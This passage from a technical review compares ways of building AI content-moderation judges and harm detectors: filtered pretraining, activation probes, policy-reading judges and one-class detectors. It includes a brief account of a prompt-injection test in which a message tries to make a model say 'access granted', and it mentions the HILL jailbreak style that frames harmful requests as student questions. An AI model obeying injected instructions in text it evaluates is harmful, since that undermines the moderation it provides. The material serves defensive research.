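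The billion-parameter models behaved roughly as this predicts. When given four worked examples in the prompt, they got steadily better at judging whether ToxiGen texts were toxic as the share of 4chan rose. Li and colleagues also used about 9,000 labelled texts to train probes, simple linear classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They fitted one to each attention head (a small component that gathers information from earlier words). The average probe was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval) in the model with 25% 4chan than in the model with none. This gain is small, but a few heads became much better at separating toxic text from the rest.

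Those few heads were useful for detoxification, or making a model's own output less toxic. The researchers steered the 30 heads they had chosen, which means they shifted the heads' activations while the model was writing. The table shows Perspective's toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, for the models' replies to ToxiGen prompts.

| Pretraining text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
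| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic by default but much easier to correct. Strong steering damaged its general ability to predict text, but weak steering did little harm. With steering, the model's advantage shrank once 4chan made up more than a tenth of the training text. The advantage also appeared after direct preference optimisation, a common training method that uses pairs of better and worse replies, with a toxicity score of 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan and 38.9 for the clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning on good replies, the difference was much smaller, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

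The detection results matter more for building a judge than the detoxification results do, but they have two weaknesses. The amount of C4 was fixed, so the models trained on more 4chan data were also trained on more text overall, which may account for part of their improvement. The test also suited the added data, since ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups and the posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where people discuss minorities constantly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would get better at detecting fraud or advice on self-harm.

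### When a whole subject is missing

Developers also filter pretraining text to keep models from learning dangerous skills, such as making biological weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such skills. They removed it from the pretraining text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to leave the rest of biology intact. Their most effective method replaced medical tokens (words or pieces of words) with a placeholder and kept the rest of the document. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

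The filtered models could still recognise medical text. When Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell medical tokens from others, the probes did only slightly worse than on an unfiltered model, and the gap was smaller for larger models. They also fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without the medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. A model trained with whole documents removed instead refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

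Rathi and Radford offer a plausible explanation for the apparent contradiction with the toxicity experiments. A model trained without medical text can treat unfamiliar words as a sign that the subject is medical. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words used in a hostile way, so unfamiliarity is little help in detecting it. They tested this explanation by training probes to separate neurology from infectious disease, both within the removed medical domain, and the filtered models struggled.

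A moderation policy usually allows some requests about a subject and prohibits others. On infectious disease, for example, a judge has to allow a question about how vaccines work and flag a request to make a virus more contagious. If its pretraining text lacked the whole subject, the judge might detect that both were unusual but be unable to distinguish the dangerous one. The filtered models performed poorly on this kind of distinction, although they are small and medicine is only a proxy for weapons knowledge.

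### Signals in the middle layers

Safety researchers have also looked for knowledge of harm in finished models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a guard model normally gives its verdict from the last one. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a detector called SIREN that reads all of them. They left the underlying model unchanged and worked in four steps:

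1. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text.
2. They trained a linear probe on each layer to separate harmful texts from safe ones, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero. They kept the activations that still had large weights.
3. They gave each layer a weight of (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min), where f is the layer's F1 score on held-out examples and the other terms are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. The worst layer thus counts for nothing and the best counts fully.
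4. They combined the weighted activations and trained a small neural network to give the verdict.

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe texts, out of 100. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, the best single-layer probes were in the middle layers and scored about 79, higher than the probe on the last layer. The full method, SIREN, averaged 86.7 over seven benchmarks, while Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model built from the same general model, averaged 83.4. Relatively few activations contained most of the information. In a model with 32,706 activations, SIREN scored 84.0 using 571 of them and 85.7 using all.

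The comparison somewhat favors SIREN because Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks. It could learn how each one defines harm, whereas Qwen3Guard applied its own policy throughout. Even so, Qwen3Guard scored higher on ToxicChat and on WildGuard's test set. On a benchmark of models' written reasoning, a fairer test because SIREN had not trained on it, SIREN still beat the guard models, by an average of 11.2 points among the larger ones.

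SIREN's probes also need labeled examples of harmful and safe text, whereas some detectors fit activations from safe text alone. The probes show that a model's activations contain enough information to separate the two kinds of text once those labels are supplied. Jiao and colleagues speculate that these signals come from the variety of harmful material in the pretraining text. That's plausible, but companies usually train general models to refuse harmful requests before release, and this training could create or sharpen the same signals. Running the probes on one model before and after its safety training would help separate the two explanations.

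### Judges trained for another task

A model can contain this information and still be a poor judge. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models to assess the general quality of chatbots' answers, rather than harm. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four of these models: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. They were built on Llama models or close relatives, which had been trained on plenty of web text.

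Huang and colleagues tested Auto-J and Prometheus on ToxicChat, with the judges' usual prompts and with prompts rewritten to ask about toxicity.

| Judge | F1, usual prompt | F1, toxicity prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 51 | 52 |
| Prometheus | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 81 |
| GPT-4 | – | 83 |

The F1 scores of Auto-J and Prometheus are worse than they look. The accuracies that Huang and colleagues report alongside them imply that F1 is again an average over the toxic and safe classes. Because most ToxicChat messages are harmless, a judge that labeled every message safe would score just under 50. Auto-J scored barely higher, even though the researchers had searched for the best threshold. Asking about toxicity raised Auto-J's score by one point and lowered Prometheus's by nearly four.

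Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers, which reproduce the verdicts they were trained on and no longer follow new instructions. To test this, they trained three models on JudgeLM's data: a Vicuna model that wrote out its verdict, the same model with a classification output, and DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of the size. All three were between 81% and 83% accurate on JudgeLM's test, and their verdicts agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4's. Since DeBERTa did about as well as the larger model, the larger model's general knowledge probably contributed little.

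The diagnosis fits most of the evidence, but Auto-J had evidently not lost all ability to follow instructions. Rewriting the prompt raised its accuracy from 72% to 87% on SALAD-Bench, a safety test in which the judge picks the better of two replies. Huang and colleagues didn't run the original Llama models on ToxicChat, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning destroyed the models' ability to recognise toxicity or whether they never had a usable one. The malformed answers that Llama 2 gave Meta before fine-tuning suggest the latter. All of these judges are from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to how a newer model would perform.

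### Which missing examples do the damage?

For small models, missing labels seem to do more damage than missing web text. The heaviest filter on C4 removed 39% of the text, including nearly everything Perspective classified as toxic, yet the model pretrained on the rest still had an average AUROC of 0.84 after fine-tuning on labelled examples. In the LMSYS moderation experiment, Vicuna-7B had ordinary pretraining text, but its F1 nearly doubled after training on labelled messages. This comparison is only rough because the experiments used different measures and tests, and neither varied both the pretraining text and the labels.

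GPT-4 scored 83 on ToxicChat without being fine-tuned as a moderation judge, so a strong general model evidently does not need that fine-tuning. However, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests.

Web text missing from pretraining matters more when the judge must make fine distinctions, such as classifying DynaHate's deliberately difficult texts or telling apart two branches of medicine, and labelled examples may not make up for it. A company that removes weapons research from its chatbot's pretraining text should therefore be cautious about building its judge from the same model. Including that research in the judge's pretraining text is less dangerous than including it in the chatbot's, because users never converse with the judge.

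## Can a written policy replace labelled examples?

A strong general model can moderate content from instructions, so a developer with no labelled violations might write down what counts as one instead. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends such a judge to developers who lack enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk on their platform. These judges let a developer add a rule without collecting examples of violations. But many of them were first trained on harmful examples under other rules, and that training doesn't always carry over to a new rule.

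### How a judge applies a policy

The process has four steps:

1. The developer writes the policy in ordinary language, with definitions, prohibitions and exceptions.
2. For each text, a program builds a prompt containing the policy, the text and the required form of the answer.
3. A reasoning model writes out how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. A faster kind of judge, called a decision model, skips the writing and calculates a score for each category in the policy.
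4. The program passes the text, blocks it or sends it to a person, depending on the verdict or on whether a score exceeds its threshold.

The developer can change a rule by editing the policy, and the new version applies to every text judged afterwards. A classifier with fixed categories, such as Bielik Guard, would need new labelled examples and retraining.

Putting a policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model's verdict will depend on it. *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), from Zentropi, a company that makes policy-reading judges, scores several models on how closely they follow a user's own criteria. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777, Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, and Llama Guard 4, a successor to Meta's original judge, scored 0.045. Zentropi designed the benchmark and sells the second-placed model, so the order of the top two means little, but bias is unlikely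 to explain why Llama Guard 4 scored so much lower.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI built them by further training gpt-oss, its general models that anyone can download, to label text by reasoning from a supplied policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three moderation tests. In the first, each model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if its verdicts matched the reference labels under every policy. The second used the public dataset Markov and colleagues released in 2022, with OpenAI's internal policies in the prompt. The third used ToxicChat, with a short hand-written policy. Safety Reasoner is a judge that OpenAI uses only internally.

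| Model | Right under all policies | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column understate a judge's accuracy on each policy, because the judge has to be right under all the policies at once. If it is right under each policy with probability p, and its errors are independent, it is right under all k policies with probability p^k. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were, but a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, and about 93% with ten.

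The extra training helped most on this test, raising the larger model's score by 13.8 points, compared with about 2.5 on each public dataset. The public datasets mostly contain familiar kinds of harm, which the original gpt-oss models could recognise fairly well. Applying several policies at once probably requires closer reading. However, OpenAI does not say whether the policies in the test were new to the model. If they resembled the ones used in training, the 13.8 points would overstate the benefit to an outside developer with an unusual policy.

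OpenAI acknowledges two limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. The reasoning also takes too much time and computing power to run on all content. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner assesses. This saves money but limits recall, because Safety Reasoner never receives the violations that the small classifiers miss. If they forward 80% of violations and the judge catches 90% of those, the whole system catches 72%. The small classifiers also need labelled examples to learn from, and a new rule may have no suitable ones.

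The written reasoning can help a moderator understand a verdict, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. A judge must also ignore any instructions in the text it is judging. OpenAI ran a similar test, in which a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the original gpt-oss models. These tests used the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ in moderation, but the drop is a bad sign for a judge that will often read hostile text.

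### Decision models

Reasoning judges are too slow for live chat. As an alternative, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) propose PolicyLM-1.7B in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. This decision model from the company Musubi scores a message against several categories of a supplied policy at once. It needs less than 50 milliseconds per check, whereas models that generate text take seconds, according to Сизов (2026) in *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*. Interest in decision models grew rapidly in September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released one called Jev, and OpenAI and Amazon soon released their own.

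The user gives Vitund's *cox-1-3b* a text and some questions with fixed options, and the model returns a probability for every option in one pass. It can't give an answer outside those options. The user can automate decisions above a chosen probability and refer the rest to someone else.

Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* explains how an earlier, smaller version of Musubi's model does this. The prompt lists the policy's categories, each preceded by a special marker, and then gives the text. The model processes the whole prompt and turns its activations at each marker into a probability for the category it marks.

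Low prices matter because the model must reprocess the policy with every message. With a 900-token policy and 100-token messages, a million messages require processing a billion tokens. At the prices Zentropi lists, that would cost about $2,500 with GPT-5.4 and $10 with CoPE-B-S1, before any discount for repeated text.

Small models' verdicts may depend little on the policy, though. Baseten warns that PolicyLM-1B's verdicts depend mostly on the content itself, so a developer who edits one rule can't rely on the verdict changing. That is a serious weakness in a product whose main attraction is that developers can change the rules without retraining. PolicyLM-1.7B may be better at this. A developer can check by changing one clause and scoring the same texts again.

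Choosing a threshold also normally requires labelled examples, that is, texts whose correct verdicts are known. PolicyLM-1B's default threshold is 0.46 for its built-in harm categories but only 0.115 for a custom policy, because custom scores tend to be low. A developer with a new rule has no labelled examples for it, and has to hope that a threshold suited to other policies will suit this one.

### Examples under other rules

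"No examples needed" usually means that no examples of the new rule are needed. *Railz*, a small open judge with 0.6 billion parameters, accepts any list of prohibited categories at the time of use. But its developer trained it on the harm labels in AEGIS 2.0, so it had already learned from plenty of harmful text. The developer also tested it on pairs in which the text stays the same and a change of policy should reverse the verdict. The judge evidently uses the policy, but it got only 75% of these pairs right.

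OpenAI says little about the texts it used to train gpt-oss-safeguard, except that it added no biological or cybersecurity data. But a model can hardly learn to label text under a policy without some labelled texts.

Earlier training can also leave a judge with preferences that no policy mentions. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) compared requests about China with similar requests about other places. Perplexity's decision model rated the requests about China 16 points more deserving of restriction on a 100-point scale. Leybovich attributes this gap to Qwen, the Chinese model family on which Perplexity built its model, and found no such gap in OpenAI's decision model. Leybovich's company sells a fix for the problem, so these findings call for some caution. But a developer whose policy doesn't mention China would be unlikely to look for this error.

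### Training on one policy, judging by another

The clearest test of whether judges can switch policies uses images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a benchmark of 62 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair contains something harmful, and the other is a copy in which an image editor has changed only that part, such as by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled every picture under five policies, ranging from L1, which makes every picture safe, to L5, which forbids even a kiss and makes 59% of the pictures unsafe.

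The researchers then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, with each copy learning from verdicts under one policy. Some copies received supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct answers. Others received reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and earns a reward when the verdict is right. The scores below are F1 out of 100, except under L1, where no picture is unsafe and the researchers used accuracy.

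| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Supervised training on L1 produced a judge that labelled every picture safe under every policy. Every correct answer in its training data was "safe", so it could answer every training example correctly without using the policy. Fine-tuning a judge this way on only safe text would carry the same risk.

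Reinforcement learning on L1 mostly preserved the model's scores under the other policies, but the model barely learned L1. After training, it still flagged half the pictures under a policy that permits all of them. It transferred better largely because training had changed it less.

The supervised copy trained on L5 lost about seven points on L1 and one on L2, gained a little on L3 and L4, and gained 14 on L5. It beat the reinforcement-learning copy under every policy except L1. These figures don't really support Piao and colleagues' conclusion that training on L5 also causes severe drops under the permissive policies. The collapse after L1 training therefore seems to come more from one-sided labels than from supervised training itself.

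Some of the higher scores are also less impressive than they look. A judge that flagged every picture under L5 would have 100% recall and 59% precision, for an F1 of 74 (2 × 0.59 / 1.59 = 0.74). Both the untrained model and the reinforcement-learning copy scored below that. Of the models in the table, only the supervised copy clearly learned L5.

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when the training data contains both safe and unsafe pictures. On SafeEditBench, the supervised guard model QwenGuard-7B averaged 32.8, while a model that Piao and colleagues trained on the same data with reinforcement learning averaged 45.6. But the untrained model averaged 48.7, so neither kind of training improved the ability to follow unfamiliar policies. Training on edited pairs raised the average to 49.4, a gain too small to mean much with so few pictures. The researchers' full method was meant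 to produce a judge that adapts to any policy, but it still depended on a large collection of harmful material, because it begins by teaching the model to describe about 100,000 internet images with various kinds of unsafe content.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from text. It trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. Another model rewrote each case in several forms, including conversations and logs of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The cases had no custom policies, yet the judge's F1 rose from 4.3 to 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether an agent's log breaks a supplied policy, and from 56.7 to 74.9 on DynaBench, which supplies a policy with each interaction. Much of the improvement probably came from training on unfamiliar formats, since the original model had also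 failed on agent logs without a policy.

Pham and colleagues then added cases based on the policies in PolicyGuardBench's own training set. The judge's score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its score rose only from 74.9 to 75.3 on DynaBench and from 66.4 to 66.5 on ATBench. ATBench tests judges on agent logs without supplied policies, so a large gain there was unlikely. The small gain on DynaBench is more disappointing because DynaBench, like PolicyGuardBench, requires the judge to apply a supplied policy. The judge had apparently learned more about one family of policies than about how to follow policies in general.

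PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised judge, had the same problem. It scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench but 72.0 on DynaBench, slightly below Pham and colleagues' much smaller model. GPT-5.2, a general model, scored 81.8 on PolicyGuardBench and 76.9 on DynaBench. For a developer with an unusual policy, a strong general model looks safer than a small judge that does well on other policies.

### One rule and three posts

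Even a judge that follows a policy perfectly needs a policy that settles the case. Suppose a town's online forum adopts this rule:

> Posts must not reveal where a private individual lives. They may name a street or district if a stranger could not find the home from it.

One post reads, "Dana Whitlock lives at 14 Mill Lane. Go and tell her what you think." This plainly breaks the rule, so a labelled example would add almost nothing.

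Another post reads, "Dana lives on Mill Lane, near the bakery." The rule covers it, but the answer depends on how long the street is and how hard the stranger is willing to look. Adding two examples to the policy would help, and requires no training. The forum could allow "lives on Station Road, by the park" and forbid "the only house on Station Road with a blue door".

Suppose someone writes, "Dana's hair salon at 14 Mill Lane is open on Saturdays." Dana runs the salon from her front room and advertises the address. Read literally, the rule forbids the post, although whoever wrote the rule was presumably worried about harassment. The judge can't settle this by reasoning more, because the rule's author never considered such a case. Someone at the forum has to decide, and reasonable people may disagree.

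The forum might add an exception for addresses that a business advertises. That would allow the salon post, but also this one: "Dana, who reported us to the council, is at her salon at 14 Mill Lane until six. Drop by." If the forum kept a few hostile posts like this one as test cases, it would notice the loophole before adopting the exception. The forum could also ask a model to write such cases from the rule, much as Anthropic uses a written constitution to generate training data.

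ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) announces a workshop where people can try out policies in this way. ROOST, a non-profit that develops open safety tools, asked participants to bring the rules for one topic and three to five examples, each with a right answer they had an opinion about. That many examples are enough to expose a badly worded rule, but too few to establish that a judge is accurate. A judge that is right only 55% of the time would get all five examples right about once in 20 tries.

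## Can a detector learn from safe text alone?

A judge that reads a written policy has usually learned from harmful examples labelled under somebody else's rules. One-class detection tries to do without such examples. The developer trains a detector on safe text, which is plentiful, and the detector flags anything that differs. Banks can look for fraud in the same way, because they have millions of normal payments and few confirmed frauds.

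A one-class detector gives each text an anomaly score, which is high when the text is unlike the safe examples. Safe text is also enough to set the threshold for flagging, so the detector needs no harmful examples. In principle, it could catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but only if the harmful text differs from the safe examples.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Let p0(x) be the frequency of a text x among safe texts and p1(x) its frequency among harmful ones. For any given false positive rate, the best possible detector flags the texts with the largest ratio p1(x) / p0(x). A one-class detector has no information about p1, so it flags the texts with the smallest p0(x). The two rules agree in general only if harmful texts are spread evenly over all possible texts, which they aren't.

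Suppose that two questions had these frequencies:

| Question | Among safe texts | Among harmful texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did medieval salt taxes work? | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 |
| How do I find out where my ex lives now? | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The one-class detector would flag the question about salt taxes first because it is rarer. The question about the ex is a thousand times more suspicious, but people ask it often enough for innocent reasons that it looks ordinary.

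*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related objection to many detectors of unusual inputs, whatever their purpose. These detectors usually turn an input into numerical features and measure how far those are from the features of the training data. This fails if the features don't capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The best way to measure distance also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which the developer doesn't know. Moderation adds another difficulty because an unfamiliar text can be harmless, such as the first message a service receives in Welsh.

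### Trust The Typical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-class detector called T3. The researchers collected about 40,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public sets of instructions and conversations. An appendix also lists HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot conversations from Anthropic. If T3 learned from HH-RLHF, its safe corpus wasn't entirely clean, because the researchers note elsewhere that even the preferred replies in that set include lists of profanities.

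T3 passes each prompt through three encoders, models that turn a text into a point in space so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then compares the position of a new text with the positions of m safe texts. Around every safe text, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other safe texts. Around every new text, it draws a ball that reaches the k-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts in the same batch. The balls give four features:

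- **Precision** is 1 if the new text lies inside the ball of at least one safe text, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of safe texts whose balls contain the new text, divided by k × m.
- **Recall** is the share of the safe texts that lie inside the new text's ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if the new text's ball contains at least one safe text, and 0 otherwise.

The names are unfortunate, because precision and recall here describe a text's position and have nothing to do with a judge's error rates.

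Suppose four safe texts lie on a line at 1, 2, 4 and 7, and k is 1. The distances to their nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 2 and 3. A new text at 5 lies inside the ball around 4, which runs from 2 to 6, and the ball around 7, which runs from 4 to 10. Its density is therefore 2 / (1 × 4) = 0.5.

The recall feature depends on the rest of the batch. If the only other new text is at 7.5, the ball around the text at 5 runs from 2.5 to 7.5. It contains the safe texts at 4 and 7, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. If the other new text is at 5.5, the ball runs only from 4.5 to 5.5 and contains no safe text, so recall is 0. Coverage drops from 1 to 0 for the same reason, so two of the four features change even though the text at 5 is the same.

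Four features from each of three encoders give 12 numbers per text. Ganguly and colleagues fit a density model to the numbers from safe texts to estimate how common each combination is. They tried a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped distributions, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data. Texts with rare combinations get high anomaly scores.

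The table gives AUROC on some of their test sets. DuoGuard is a small guard model.

| Harmful texts from | T3, mixture | T3, SVM | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| HatEval | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| CivilComments | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
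| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

T3 is nearly perfect on offensive social media posts but does little better than guessing on XSTest. Its accuracy also depends on the encoder. With a larger encoder of four billion parameters, the SVM version's AUROC on OffensEval fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### A mislabelled error rate

The main claim for T3 is that it produces up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. Ganguly and colleagues measure this with FPR@95, which they define as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, they report 2.0% for T3 and 75.2% for DuoGuard, which they call the best alternative, although Perspective's rate is lower in their own results, at 51.7%.

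The published numbers don't fit that definition. They are almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In one test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, T3 scored 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, the mixture version scored 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500.

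AUROC is the same under either definition, so the ranking of the methods in the table does not change. Under the corrected reading, at a false positive rate of 5%, T3 misses about 2% of the harmful texts from OffensEval, 16% to 17% from AdvBench and 78% to 88% from BeaverTails.

The low error rate comes mostly from recall and coverage, the two features that depend on the batch. With all four features, the error rate on four test sets was between 0.1% and 1.6%. With only recall and coverage, it was at most 4%. With only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch, it rose to between 21% and 35%.

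A batch containing many offensive posts from one dataset will have tight clusters, whose small balls contain few safe texts. In live traffic, however, a harmful message usually arrives among ordinary ones, so its features could look different. A service can supply T3 with batches, and Ganguly and colleagues built a version that checks 32 replies at a time while a model is still writing them. They found that it added at most 6% to the generation time. It would be more useful to know its accuracy on a batch with a single harmful reply.

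### Harm, or just a different source?

In most of T3's tests, the safe prompts come from its own safe corpus and the harmful ones from another dataset. On OffensEval, for example, T3 has to distinguish instructions written for a chatbot from offensive social media posts. A detector that simply flagged all social media posts, offensive or not, would also score close to 1.

OffensEval also contains inoffensive posts, which would make a good control. If T3 flagged them as often as the offensive ones, it would be detecting the source of the text rather than offensiveness. The same could be true of its results on the other social media datasets.

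The results suggest that the source of the text matters a good deal. BeaverTails and XSTest contain many plain questions of the kind people put to chatbots, and T3 does worst on them. Ganguly and colleagues also ran a test drawn entirely from HH-RLHF, with the preferred replies as safe text and the rejected ones as harmful. T3's AUROC was about 0.5, and every other method did equally badly. The researchers blame the toxic material in the safe text. This is reasonable, since a detector can't learn to flag profanity from a safe set that is full of it. But using one source for both sets also removed any difference in style that T3 could have used.

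T3 scored above 0.99 on harmful requests about computer code after learning only from general prompts. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature across subjects. A simpler explanation is that code looks different from most of the safe training text. Even CIDER, an older nearest-neighbour method that did much worse than guessing on BeaverTails (0.28), scored 0.89 on the code test.

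T3 also has a reported AUROC of about 0.98 for harmful prompts in 14 languages, after being trained on safe text described as English. If the safe test prompts were English too, a detector could do well on the other 13 languages by flagging any prompt that isn't in English. Before using T3 in Germany, a company would want to know how many harmless German prompts it flags.

The hardest case for this objection is HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student. After training on 1,250 ordinary prompts, T3 separated 46 HILL prompts from 250 safe ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that these prompts express harmful intent in an unusual way. That may be true, but all 46 came from one method with a recognisable style. Testing T3 on real chemistry students' questions phrased in the same way would show whether it was detecting the intent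 or the style.

### The case from OR-Bench

OR-Bench provides better evidence for T3. It contains safe prompts that chatbots often refuse because they sound dangerous, along with toxic prompts that they should refuse. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on another 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. Because the safe and toxic prompts came from the same benchmark, T3 was less able to tell them apart by differences in source.

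The SVM version had an AUROC of 0.93 and the mixture version 0.91, compared with 0.93 for DuoGuard and 0.89 for a small Llama Guard 3. With about 5% of safe prompts flagged, T3 missed 22% to 25% of toxic prompts, Llama Guard 15% and DuoGuard 44%. The researchers present T3's figures as a 75% reduction in over-refusal compared with older one-class methods, but they have again mislabelled the error rate, which counts toxic prompts that got through.

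T3 did this without any toxic examples, which is impressive, but it had the advantage of learning from OR-Bench's own safe prompts, while the guard models had to rely on their earlier training. To repeat this result, a developer would need several thousand prompts that sound harmful but that someone has confirmed are safe. Confirming them means examining cases near the boundary, which takes much the same judgement as labelling harmful examples, though it would spare the labellers the worst material.

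T3 needs little data for less demanding uses. With 1,000 safe prompts, its AUROC reached about 0.9 on most benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues recommend using T3 to screen for obvious outliers and a reasoning model to classify cases that depend on intent.

### Looking inside the model

A detector can also read a language model's activations, as supervised probes such as SIREN do. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-class approach instead. The method records about 4,000 activations from one layer at the end of a model's reply to a prompt. Distances tend to become uninformative with so many dimensions, because small random differences add up and hide the important ones.

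Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, deals with this in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations for safe texts, translates them into 16,384 features. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero, so that only about 100 are active for a typical text.
2. K-means clustering divides the safe texts into between 50 and 200 groups and finds the average, or centre, of each.
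3. A mask keeps the features that are most often active across all the safe texts, between 25 and 400 of them, and ignores the rest.
4. The detector assigns a new text to the nearest centre μ and calculates its anomaly score, s(x) = Σ |z(j) − μ(j)|, where z(j) is the text's value for feature j and the sum covers only the features in the mask.

Suppose a cluster's centre is (3, 1, 0, 2) and a new text has the features (5, 1, 4, 2). If the mask drops the third feature, the score is |5 − 3| + |1 − 1| + |2 − 2| = 2. Without the mask, the score would be 6, mostly because of the third feature, which is seldom active. In practice, the mask raised AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss 20B and 0.09 on Gemma 4 26B, and made almost no difference on the other four models.

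A second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate mask for each cluster and usually a small adjustment to the autoencoder. It then measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the new text's activations.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful text from ToxiGen and jailbreaks from HarmBench. They compared the methods with older one-class methods and with a linear probe trained on labelled safe and harmful texts. The table shows the highest score of any safe-only method for each model with at least eight billion parameters. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 5%.

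| Model | AUROC, safe-only | AUROC, probe | Recall, safe-only | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 69.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.942 | 0.993 | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.925 | 0.990 | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64.2% | 94.2% |

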